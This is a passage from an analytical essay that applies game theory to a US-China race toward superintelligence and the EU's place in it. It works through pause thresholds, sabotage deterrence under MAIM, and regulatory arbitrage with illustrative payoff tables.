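where e is about 2.72. For level countries P is one half. A country that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ and s is the safety level of a racer. With σ at 0.1, B is 1.5 and the odds rise about four and a half times. Level countries start with even odds, so a lone racer wins 82 per cent of the time and a lone pauser 18 per cent.

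A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if the other country does. If the winner loses control, both get −C. The risk of losing control depends only on the winner's safety level, because the contest ends when one country has ASI.

To find when a pause is the best reply, start with a rival that pauses. By racing, a country raises its chance of winning from P to a higher figure, P⁺, and the increase is worth (P⁺ − P)W. But with probability P⁺(1 − s) it wins and then loses control, in which case it suffers C and also forfeits the win, worth 1. Pausing is at least as good when

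P⁺(1 − s)(1 + C) ≥ (P⁺ − P)W.

This is close to the RAND comparison of c with g. Solving for C gives

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1.

Now suppose the rival races. By pausing, a country lowers its own chance of winning from P to P⁻. The loss is worth (P − P⁻)sW, where the s appears because coming first behind a racing rival is only a prize if the AI stays under control. In return, the country makes the outcome safe whenever it wins anyway. Pausing is at least as good when

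P⁻(1 − s)(1 + C) ≥ (P − P⁻)sW, or

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1.

In these formulas, P is a country's own chance of winning at equal speed, so the country that is behind has a smaller P and needs a larger C before it will pause.

The last condition reflects the big difference from the RAND model, where one racer is enough to cause the damage, so c no longer affects a country's choice once its rival is racing. In this model, a careful winner prevents the damage. A country that is level with its rival and pauses alone cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15 per cent to about 12 per cent. If C is large enough, that reduction is worth the lost chance of winning.

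For evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest with σ at 0.1, pausing is the best reply to a pause once C reaches about 1.6, and to a race once C reaches about 8.9. Between those values, the countries are in a trust game. The payoffs with C at 3 are as follows:

| C = 3 | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | **0.50, 0.50** | −0.19, 0.33 |
| **US races** | 0.33, −0.19 | **−0.03, −0.03** |

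Here a country should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 48 per cent likely to pause.

### The four worlds

Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds" according to which outcomes are equilibria. When one country is ahead, which world applies depends on whether the laggard would race against a pausing leader and whether the leader would race against a racing laggard.

| | Leader would race against a racing laggard | Leader would pause anyway |
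|---|---|---|
| **Laggard would race against a pausing leader** | Preemption: both race | Subversion: the leader pauses and the laggard races |
| **Laggard would pause if the leader did** | Trust: both pause or both race | Safe Harmony: both pause |

Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma but is broader. Under preemption, a leader may be willing to pause if the laggard also pauses, but still race because the laggard won't agree to do so.

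Subversion requires one country to have a clear lead. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both countries moved at equal speed. This lead gives it room to be careful, and it pauses once C reaches about 1.4, even if the laggard races. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. Between those two values of C, the leader's restraint gives the laggard a better chance of winning.

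Roussel and colleagues say that Preemption dominates when the rivals are nearly level, but their formulas only partly support this. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, racing is the only equilibrium for level countries when C is below 1.6. That threshold rises to 3.1 when the leader has a 79 per cent chance of winning at equal speed, then falls as the gap widens further. Level countries have the widest range of C in which mutual racing is one possible equilibrium, up to 8.9, but also the widest range in which mutual pausing is an equilibrium. As the gap grows, the laggard has more to gain from racing against a paused leader, and the value of C needed to deter it rises from 1.6 towards 4.2.

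So the model gives some support to a view that seems at first to contradict it. In a March 2025 essay for Lawfare, Goldstein and Salib argue that the closer a contest for a powerful military technology is, the more sense a truce makes, because cooperation could bring the technology to both powers at about the same time and so preserve the balance between them. The model cannot represent that outcome, since one country always wins the contest, but in it a truce between equals is still easier to sustain than one that freezes one side's lead. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) likewise argues that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that keeps it in second place for good.

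The thresholds also move with the other two quantities. For level countries they are:

| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | Pause is the best reply to a pause when C is at least | Pause is the best reply to a race when C is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

A smaller prize for winning makes restraint easier. The table shows that a higher σ does too, because racing then does less to help a country win. Doubling σ cuts a lone racer's chance of winning from 82 to 68 per cent. Roussel and colleagues present σ as doubt about whether ASI is possible at all, and conclude that such doubt favours a pause. In the formulas, however, somebody always develops ASI, and σ only affects who.

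Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. This conclusion holds in both the Trust and Safe Harmony worlds, but the two call for different policies. In Safe Harmony, restraint would hold without inspections because neither country would have a reason to race. The sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Those tools are most useful in a trust game, where each side's restraint depends on what it expects of the other, so the two essays fit together best if Part I is read as describing a trust game.

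### What a pausing country is doing

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a moratorium on work towards superintelligence, set out in a draft treaty between the US and China. The treaty sets thresholds above which the parties would monitor or prohibit large training runs. It also restricts research in sensitive areas, because better algorithms and hardware gradually lower the computing power a dangerous system needs.

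In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, when both countries pause, one of them still gets ASI, so "pause" means slow and perfectly safe development. The assumption of perfect safety favours pausing, since a careful project would have less of an advantage over a hasty one if it could also fail.

A small change to the model shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a country that stops cannot win, so a lone racer always does, and that if both stop, each values the resulting status quo at 0.5, the same as a mutual pause before. A lone racer now gets 0.85 − 0.15C. If one country stops, the other's best reply is to stop too when that payoff is no more than 0.5, so C must reach 2.3 instead of 1.6. If a government valued a world without ASI at only 0.2, C would have to reach 4.3.

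The change matters more against a racing rival. A country that stops then gets −0.15C, while one that races gets 0.425 − 0.15C. The 0.15C loss is the same whether the country stops or races, so it cancels out, as in the RAND model, and racing is better by 0.425 however bad a loss of control would be. Safe Harmony disappears, because it existed only when a pausing country had an 18 per cent chance of reaching ASI first and doing so safely.

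Roussel and colleagues therefore show that a self-interested state might choose careful over hasty development, even if no other state does. For a real ban, their modified model still allows a stable agreement, but only as a trust game, and with a higher threshold unless governments are quite content to live without ASI. This result is weaker than their title implies, but it still refutes the claim that a moratorium is always against a state's interest.

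### A rival that does not share the fear

The thresholds above assume that both governments see the same danger. Roussel and colleagues treat C as an objective fact common to both players and leave differing beliefs about it for future work.

Differing beliefs can undo the result, as unequal costs did in the RAND model. Suppose evenly matched countries play the winner-takes-all game with σ at 0.1, and the US puts C at 5 while China puts it at 1. Racing is China's dominant strategy because its C is below 1.6. The US would pause if China did, but its C is below 8.9, so its best reply to a racing China is to race. Mutual racing is therefore the only equilibrium. If the US feared disaster enough to put C above 8.9, it would pause even if China raced. China would then win 82 per cent of the time, with a 15 per cent risk of disaster for both countries.

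A rival may also agree about how bad a catastrophe would be and still think it improbable. The model captures this case only partly, because a single number sets both the risk and the speed of racing. Lowering the risk from 15 per cent to 1 per cent therefore also makes the boost from racing much smaller. But a confident government might think it could race just as fast at a 1 per cent risk. With the original boost and a 1 per cent risk, a country that is level in the race would match a rival's pause only if a catastrophe were about 38 times as bad as a safe win is good.

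Even if the US and China both rightly fear a race, they may race anyway because neither is sure that the other fears it. To hold back, the US must believe that China shares its fear and expects the US to hold back. In the RAND example, the US holds back only if it is at least 64 per cent sure that China will too. Suppose it is 80 per cent sure that China fears a race as much as it does, and 75 per cent sure that a fearful China would risk holding back. If a China without that fear would certainly race, the probability of Chinese restraint is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 per cent, so the US races.

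*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction and so underestimate the risk of losing control. Roussel and colleagues reply in part that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, pointing to warnings from scientists, opinion polls and new government institutes for AI safety. But much of that evidence is American or British, and the model requires both powers to be afraid. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), the US and China each see the other as the problem.

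Some critics go further and say that China would exploit American restraint. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), a US security think tank, argues that China knows it is behind in advanced AI models and the hardware to run them, and so gains by slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. It expects China's rulers to ensure that any agreed rules are not followed at home, and compares this with Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union under nuclear arms control. In the terms of the model, NIPP sees China as the laggard in Preemption or Subversion. This position is coherent, and Salib's point about second place gives it some support. But it is a claim about China's payoffs, which depend on how much danger China's leaders see, and even a laggard will pause if it fears catastrophe enough.

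Another reply is that both sides see the danger but will race anyway. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that ignoring the risk of extinction is rational because the risk falls on everyone while supremacy goes only to the winner. This doesn't follow, because a country that destroys itself loses everything it had, however many others it also destroys. Its payoff should therefore include its own losses in full. The shared risk cancels out only when the rival will cause it anyway, which is the case Tan models. If the rival might hold back, a country that races creates a danger to itself that it could have avoided.

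Fear of superintelligence and the desire to build it also tend to come from the same belief, that it would be very powerful. Katzke and Futerman point out that a state unaware of what superintelligence could do would have little reason to race for it. A Chinese government that regarded it as science fiction would probably invest in ordinary commercial AI. The rival that breaks a trust game has to believe both that superintelligence would be powerful enough to decide the balance of power and that its own engineers could keep control of it. It is easy to imagine a government that believes both. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, thinks that if superintelligence turned out to share human values reasonably well, the advantage from breaking an agreement would be so great that any treaty looks unstable.

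A government that does not fear ASI may still fear how its rivals will respond to its AI program. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, argue that if adversaries see American AI as a severe enough threat, they become more likely to take extreme action to prevent it, and that the US could protect itself by showing that it would not use powerful AI against them. This restraint concerns how a country uses AI more than how fast it builds it, but it gives even a confident leader a selfish reason to reassure its rival. Manheim proposes that countries publicly agree to make any country that defects lose more than it gained. Salib wants the US to be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal on the pace of AI. Either threat would lower the payoff from racing, even for a government that sees no danger in ASI itself, if that government believed the others would carry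 it out.

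## The case that threats of sabotage decide the outcome

In the models so far, a country can answer a racing rival only by racing or holding back. In practice, it could also attack the rival's AI programme, for example by corrupting a training run or bombing a data centre. If both sides can do this, they might hold back for fear of being attacked, or each might try to attack first.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

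*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) presents the hopeful version of this case, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

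They reason that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival because the rival could either lose control of it, endangering everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. A small lead might be enough for that dominance. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a lead could widen quickly once one side automates AI research, because each better system would speed up work on the next.

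Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would start with covert sabotage and escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. Starting with milder attacks gives the rival a chance to back down. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) distinguishes a world where states actually escalate in this way from one where the threat alone makes them police themselves, which is the outcome MAIM is meant to produce.

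### What the threat needs

In the RAND example with a shared cost of 10, mutual restraint gives each country 60, while a country that races alone gets 66 and leaves its rival with 34.

Now suppose the US holds back but sabotages China if it sees China racing. The US detects a race 80 per cent of the time, and its attacks work half the time, so 40 per cent of Chinese bids fail. A failed bid leaves China with 60 minus a loss L, for wasted investment and wrecked equipment. Restraint is China's best reply when

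60 ≥ 0.6 × 66 + 0.4 × (60 − L),

which means L must be at least 9. If the US detected only 40 per cent of races, L would have to be at least 24.

The US must also leave a restrained China alone. If false alarms led the US to successfully sabotage a restrained China 20 per cent of the time, the loss needed in the original example would double to 18.

China must also believe that the US would carry out its threat. Suppose the US discovers the race too late to join it. Its payoff is 34 if it does nothing and returns to 60 if it attacks successfully. At even odds of success, attacking raises its expected payoff by 13, so it will attack only if it expects to lose less than that as a result. A 1 per cent chance of a nuclear war that loses 2,000 is an expected loss of 20, so the threat would not be credible.

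A Nash equilibrium can include an empty threat. If China believes a US threat and holds back, the US never has to carry it out, so the two strategies are best replies to each other even if carrying out the threat would be ruinous for the US. Game theorists exclude such bluffs with a stricter standard, subgame perfection, which requires a plan to be a best reply even in the situations it is meant to prevent. MAIM's threat of sabotage has to meet this standard to be convincing.

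David Abecassis gives a longer list of conditions in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). It adds that states must be able to communicate a clear red line, meaning the act that triggers a response, and that it must be impossible for any state to reach the dangerous capability without crossing that line. The threatened state must also weigh costs and benefits when deciding how to act.

### Root's sequence of games

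*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper from June 2026, reaches a gloomier result. It begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the US and China. Mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but sabotage is the dominant strategy, so each country sabotages the other.

One way to get this result is to assume that governments care about their position relative to a rival, as Catalini and colleagues do. Suppose, for illustration, that each country grows by 6 if neither attacks. Sabotage cuts the victim's growth by 3 and the saboteur's by 1. Each country's payoff is its own growth minus half its rival's.

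| Illustrative sabotage game | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0.5, 3.5 |
| **US sabotages** | 3.5, 0.5 | **1, 1** |

Sabotage raises a country's payoff by 0.5 whatever the other does. In equilibrium both countries grow by 2, although they could have grown by 6.

Root first adds "wonder weapons", destabilising weapons that could follow from an AGI breakthrough. They make the competition fiercer because each side has more to fear from the other's progress. In the illustration, if each government gave its rival's growth full weight instead of half, the gain from sabotage would rise from 0.5 to 2.

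The next step is to repeat the game, which usually helps cooperation because countries can punish cheating later. Root finds that repetition makes matters worse here, plausibly because leads carry over from one round to the next, so a country that falls behind may be too weak to punish anyone. A wonder weapon could also end the game.

Preemptive strikes, the third addition, also increase instability. Even countries that would prefer to leave each other alone may attack out of fear. Suppose peace is worth 3 to a country, striking first is worth 2 and suffering a first strike is worth 0. The country does better by striking if it thinks the chance that its rival will strike is greater than one-third. Any preparation for an attack, even a defensive one, can raise the other side's estimate above that threshold.

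Cooperation becomes possible only with Root's last addition, the cumulative existential and systemic risk from misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI. A 2 per cent annual risk of disaster looks small in a single round but adds up to 18 per cent over ten years. Suppose, in the illustration, that sabotage by either country keeps both exposed to such risks. Once the expected loss to each exceeds 0.5, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust game, as in the RAND model, but mutual sabotage is still one of its two equilibria.

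### Stable or merely tense?

States have similar powers of sabotage in MAIM and Root's opening game, but different conditions trigger an attack. Under MAIM, a state that holds back is safe, so the threat of sabotage gives it a reason to do so. In Root's game, a state gains from sabotaging even a cooperative rival, so holding back doesn't prevent an attack. In the calculation above, if the US were as likely to sabotage a restrained China as a racing one, no loss short of certain failure would deter China from racing.

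The word "stable" also causes confusion. Mutual sabotage is stable in Nash's sense, but strategists usually mean by stability that neither side has a reason to start a war in a crisis, and two countries attacking each other's data centres may be close to one. If MAIM works, nobody attacks, but only because everyone is ready to. (Roussel and colleagues' "Preemption" world is different again, since both countries race there and neither attacks.)

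Nuclear deterrence has a better claim to both kinds of stability. The trust game that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* finds in the decision to fire nuclear weapons depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack and neither being able to strike first safely. Tan derives how valuable victory must be for a nuclear first strike to pay:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage if it fails and I is the cost of striking. With π at 0.8, I at 10 and D at 1,000, a strike is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than 262.5. If D rises to 10,000, the threshold rises to 2,512.5. In Tan's winner-takes-all AGI race, with the same π and I, the threshold is only 12.5 however large D is, because waiting does not protect a country from its rival's mistakes.

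Reliable sabotage could make waiting safer, since a country that can stop its rival's project has less need to outpace that rival. But it would have to strike first to do so. RAND's Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), argues that MAIM therefore reverses the logic of MAD. The nuclear peace depended on first strikes being futile, whereas MAIM relies on them for enforcement.

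Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept the difference but deny that it is a flaw. They compare MAIM with American efforts to preempt Iran's nuclear programme. They say MAIM can work even if the victim never learns who attacked, because it does not depend on retaliation. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because China, unlike Iran, could respond with nuclear weapons.

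### Would sabotage deter anyone?

Critics doubt that states could agree on a red line. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025, with Oscar Delaney), points out that MAD has an obvious red line, a nuclear attack. For AI, Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research without human help. Abecassis objects that developers are automating research gradually, so a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, the early stages are arguably already visible in coding agents' crucial role in AI engineering.

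Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between recursion and superintelligence, which is enough time to act. They also think a red line can deter rivals even if it is vague. No rival has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack, although the US has never specified which attacks would bring a nuclear response. But a grid failure would be obvious, whereas a company might automate its research without any foreign government knowing. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

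Sabotage may also only slow a project down. Developers watch training runs closely and can return to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja rate attackers' chances higher, because large data centres give off too much heat to bury easily, most AI labs have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

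Tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments involved in a crisis, provide a little evidence. Abecassis reports that players representing the US and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret. Both projects slowed, but he has yet to see sabotage halt one. He admits that the sample is limited. The pattern looks more like Root's mutual sabotage than like deterrence.

Sabotage that only blocks a project may be a weak punishment. Iskander Rehman and two RAND colleagues argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well try. In the earlier calculation, this makes L zero, so only certain failure would deter China. The result is similar in Tan's race, where a lead is worth 80 before the investment of 10. A country would still try to lead unless sabotage succeeded at least 87.5 per cent of the time.

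Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful without stopping superintelligence. A determined rival would have to spend heavily on defences, which would reveal its intentions. They doubt that any state would continue if it expected other states to respond. This is a reasonable case that MAIM could slow a race, but it falls well short of showing that malfunction is "assured", as MAIM's full name implies.

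The most serious danger is war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says it is hard to imagine the US or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But the US risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and clear signs of an intelligence explosion might make a government willing to do so again. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Mazarr expects each side to watch the other with near-paranoia, and warns that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could then prevent the strike.

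Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers with or without MAIM. They are right that a government might consider a preventive attack even if nobody had proposed a doctrine for it. But declaring a readiness to attack gives the other side more reason to expect an attack, and that expectation starts the war in the strike game above.

### Restraint, assurance and resilience

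Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the US and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Both countries could still develop AI as fast as they liked. The US would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing so that it does not fall far behind, and harden its society and infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience, and say that their strategy is not meant to win the race or limit its pace.

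The two camps disagree about data centres. Mazarr wants states to disperse and fortify them so that no first strike could succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because a hidden and fortified race would make panic more likely.

Both have a point, because hardening makes attacks less likely but racing more attractive. Suppose hardening cut the chance of successful sabotage in the earlier example from one half to one tenth. An attack would then be worth 2.6 to the US instead of 13, so the US would be less tempted to strike. But only 8 per cent of Chinese bids would fail, and the loss needed to deter China would rise from 9 to 69.

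Mazarr can accept that trade because he expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, in many small steps, with no single moment when one country could take over. If he is right, a country loses less by coming second. In the RAND example, cutting the first-mover advantage from 80 to 20 would lower the racing gain to 4, below the shared cost of 10, so mutual restraint would be an equilibrium even without threats of sabotage. He concedes that a sudden threshold could change everything, and a promise not to attack would then be hard to keep.

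Sabotage could also back up an agreement. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends a scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and deliberately enters a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". Public research would make cheating easier to detect. Abecassis would draw the red line much earlier than MAIM does, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. That line would be easier to monitor and enforce but would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

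## What changes when the EU is a third player

A search in late 2026 found no published model that solves a three-player game among the EU, the US and China. GDEF's working paper *The AI Governance Trilemma* (2026), one of a few works that come close in name, calls the three regimes a Bayesian game, in which no government is sure what the others want. It sorts the regimes by which of three aims each gives up (speed of innovation, safety or competitiveness) and states the condition an equilibrium would have to meet. But it gives no payoffs, so it cannot derive an equilibrium. It also wrongly describes the AI Act as fully effective from August 2025, when many of the Act's duties had yet to apply.

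Perboli, Simionato and Pratali (2025) compare the three regimes in much more detail in *Navigating the AI regulatory landscape*, but they don't model a game. They sketch four futures: incompatible national systems, gradual convergence, a new global body backed by a treaty, and large technology firms that enforce standards through their control of computing power. They think some mixture would be best. A game could be used to test whether each government would want to stick to its part of the mixture. Cai (2026) also compares three paradigms of governance in *Triadic Contest*.

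Formal models tend to leave out the EU. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms and suggest that their results might also apply to the US and China. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary regulator for AI developers and lists as an open problem that American and Chinese government programmes could bypass it. Roussel and colleagues leave a version with more than two states to future work.

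The gap is partly due to the EU's usual role as a regulator. Two published models deal with the choice of rules.

### Strict rules as a route to digital sovereignty

*AI regulatory strategies for digital sovereignty* (Papyshev and Chan, 2026) models the EU's attempt to gain digital sovereignty, roughly the ability to control the technology its economy depends on. Strict rules can protect local firms' share of the European market, but Europe can also lose access to the leading technology, most of it American. Papyshev and Chan find that strictness is rational for the EU regulator only if the rules constrain foreign firms disproportionately and the foreign lead is significant but not overwhelming.

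An invented example shows why both conditions matter. Its numbers and its rule for who wins the market are not from Papyshev and Chan. A European AI product is worth 10 to the EU, and everyone uses whichever product is better. Strict rules reduce the American product's value by 3 and the European product's by 1. The EU places an extra value of 4 on a European firm winning the market.

| Value of the American product | EU payoff under light rules | EU payoff under strict rules |
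|---|---|---|
| 9 (no lead) | 14: the European firm wins | 13: the European firm wins |
| 11 (moderate lead) | 11: the American firm wins | **13: the European firm wins** |
| 15 (overwhelming lead) | 15: the American firm wins | 12: the American firm wins |

Strict rules help only in the middle row. In the first row, the European firm would have won anyway, so the rules only cause a loss of 1. In the last row, Europeans still use the American product, but the rules make it worse. If the rules took 3 off both products, they would never change the winner, so they would never help.

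Real EU rules may not meet the first condition. ITIF, a Washington think tank critical of European digital regulation, points out that the EU's Digital Markets Act covers five US companies but only one Chinese service, and that US companies have paid 83 per cent of fines under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. But this mainly shows that large firms attract large fines. Small firms may still find it harder to comply. Perboli and colleagues report an estimate that the AI Act adds about €29,000, or 17 per cent, to the cost of a product that takes €170,000 to develop, though the figure falls to about 9 per cent if developers would have done some of the work anyway. Microsoft could easily absorb that cost, but it would be a serious burden for a start-up.

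Papyshev and Chan apply their model to the AI Act's provisions on general-purpose AI models, which affect a small number of developers, most of them foreign. The first condition is therefore more plausible for those provisions than for the Act as a whole, so neither set of figures is conclusive.

The second condition looks harder to meet. *Can the EU reconcile digital sovereignty and economic competitiveness* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), notes that the EU does not lead in most of the technologies likely to drive growth, and concludes that it has to stay open to foreign technologies. If the American lead in frontier models is already overwhelming, strict rules fail in Papyshev and Chan's model.

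That advice is about market power, though, and their description of the dilemma leaves out accidents. A government that expects strict rules to prevent harm has another reason to adopt them. In the example, a safety benefit worth more than 3 would justify strict rules even in the last row.

### The regulatory game

*AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) adds companies as players. The game starts within one jurisdiction and has three steps. First, a government decides whether to regulate conduct on its territory. Next, companies comply, leave the market, or evade the rules by moving the regulated activity abroad while still serving the same customers. Lawyers call this last option regulatory arbitrage. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to cover conduct abroad.

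Google Books is their example of successful arbitrage. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on copyright law's fair-use defence, then offered the service in Europe too. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 is an example of the third step. After a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails stored in Europe to the FBI, Congress required US companies to comply with warrants for data wherever they stored it.

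Lancieri and colleagues put the word "model" in quotation marks and attach no payoffs to the steps. With invented payoffs, the local game is easy to solve backwards from the last step. Suppose a company earns 10 in the EU, complying costs it 4 and moving abroad costs it 1. Evasion harms the EU by 3, and extending the law to companies that have moved costs the EU 2. The EU would extend the law, so a company that moved would still have to comply and would end up with 5. The company foresees this and complies at once, which leaves it with 6. If extending the law cost the EU 4, the EU would tolerate evasion, and the company would move and keep 9. If complying cost the company 11 and extending the law still cost the EU 2, the company would leave Europe altogether.

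In the global version, companies can also influence foreign governments by sharing the profits of arbitrage with them. Lancieri and colleagues cite Ireland, which attracted technology firms with low taxes and light regulation while other EU countries bore some of the cost. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched its incentives. Governments can also use regulation to shut out foreign products and favour their own industries.

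Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible outcomes. Which one occurs depends on how far governments' preferences differ and how much companies lose by making separate versions of a product.

| Outcome | When it arises | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Governments tolerate some arbitrage, and adapting products is cheap | Consumer protection |
| International harmonisation | Separate rules are costly, and governments can bridge their differences | Antitrust policy |
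| Brussels effect | Companies adopt one large market's strict rules everywhere, and other governments do not object | USB-C charging on iPhones |
| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Content moderation |

The outcome depends heavily on how governments abroad respond. In the strictness game from earlier, each government's best reply was 2 plus half the other's level, and both settled on 4. If the EU becomes more worried about AI and its best reply rises to 5 plus half the US level, the EU settles on 8 and the US moves up to 6 in response to the stricter European rules.

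Now suppose the US sees strict European rules as a chance to attract business, so its best reply is 6 minus half the EU level. Before the EU's preferences changed, both would again have settled on 4. Afterwards, the EU ends up at 6.4 and the US at 2.8, so the same change in the EU now leads the US to loosen its rules.

Lancieri and colleagues think the second pattern fits AI better. In a summary of their article, they describe President Trump's January 2025 executive order, which rescinded several of the previous administration's AI safety measures, as a signal to companies that the US would regulate lightly. They expect fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation, perhaps including some harmonisation between the US and Europe that would leave China more isolated. They think neither global harmonisation nor a Brussels effect is likely, because governments regard AI as too important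 to let someone else write the rules. Weymouth's *Digital Disintegration* similarly describes governments reshaping digital rules around sovereignty as they try to contain the power of large technology firms.

The AI Act is meant to prevent arbitrage by covering any provider whose systems affect the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It may not fully succeed. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unclear whether that law applies to training outside the EU, so developers have a reason to train elsewhere. Developers can also withhold models from Europe, as Apple and Meta have done with some of theirs, citing legal uncertainty.

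The AI Act may have only a limited Brussels effect. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports an argument by Christoph that companies can split AI compliance by region more easily than they could split data protection, so the Act's influence abroad is not guaranteed. Frontier general-purpose AI is the exception. If reducing a risk requires changing the model itself, a developer may prefer to make the change once for everyone, provided the EU specifies its requirements early enough. This exception matters here because the US and China are racing to build frontier models.

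Lancieri and colleagues also say they would change their minds about harmonisation if there were a growing international consensus that AI threatens humanity and needs safeguards like those for nuclear weapons. In the race models, this would mean governments agreeing that the shared cost is high. The regulatory game and the race are therefore less separate than they appear in the literature.

### A three-player illustration

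The following game combines the choice of whether to race with the choice of rules. Its numbers are invented and do not describe any published model.

The US, China and the EU each choose whether to race or restrain. The US and China each gain 16 from racing, as in the earlier RAND example, while the EU gains 4 because it starts further behind. If anyone races, all three suffer a shared loss of 10. Each racer also loses 5, for example in money and talent diverted from other uses. For simplicity, a player's gain from racing is the same however many others race. The table shows how much a player gains or loses by switching from restraint to racing.

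| | No other country races | At least one other country races |
|---|---|---|
| **US or China** | 16 − 5 − 10 = +1 | 16 − 5 = +11 |
| **EU** | 4 − 5 − 10 = −11 | 4 − 5 = −1 |

Racing is the dominant strategy for the US and China, while the EU's is restraint, so in the only equilibrium the first two race and the EU holds back. The EU is better off by 1 than if it joined the race, but it still suffers the full shared loss of 10 because its restraint does not reduce the danger.

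The EU could also start racing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends that the EU combine strict regulation with an aggressive industrial policy that fosters European AI champions. In the example, if such a policy raised the EU's gain from racing above 5, its best reply to a race already under way would be to join. If the gain rose above 15, the EU would race even if nobody else did.

A third serious racer would make restraint harder to sustain, as Roussel and colleagues expect. In the earlier example with a shared cost of 25, the US needed to be 64 per cent sure that China would hold back. If the EU were an equal competitor and the gain from racing stayed at 16, the US would need to be 64 per cent sure that both China and the EU would hold back. If their decisions were independent, it would need to be 80 per cent sure of each.

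If the EU instead stays out of the race but penalizes anyone who races, the game between the US and China changes as follows.

| EU penalty on each racer | Gain from racing if the rival restrains | Gain from racing if the rival races | Confidence in the rival needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | +11 | No level is enough |
| 2 | −1 | +9 | 90 per cent |
| 6 | −5 | +5 | 50 per cent |
| 12 | −11 | −1 | None |

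A penalty of 2 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust game, because neither the US nor China would race if the other held back. Each would have to be 90 per cent sure of the other's restraint before holding back, which is a lot to ask of these two governments. Between 1 and 11, each point of penalty lowers the required confidence by 10 percentage points. Only a penalty above 11 would lead each to hold back even if the other raced, making mutual restraint the only equilibrium.

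In this example, a fairly weak third player can change the kind of game the two stronger ones are playing, because the gain from racing alone is small. If that gain were 6 instead of 1, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma with a penalty of 2.

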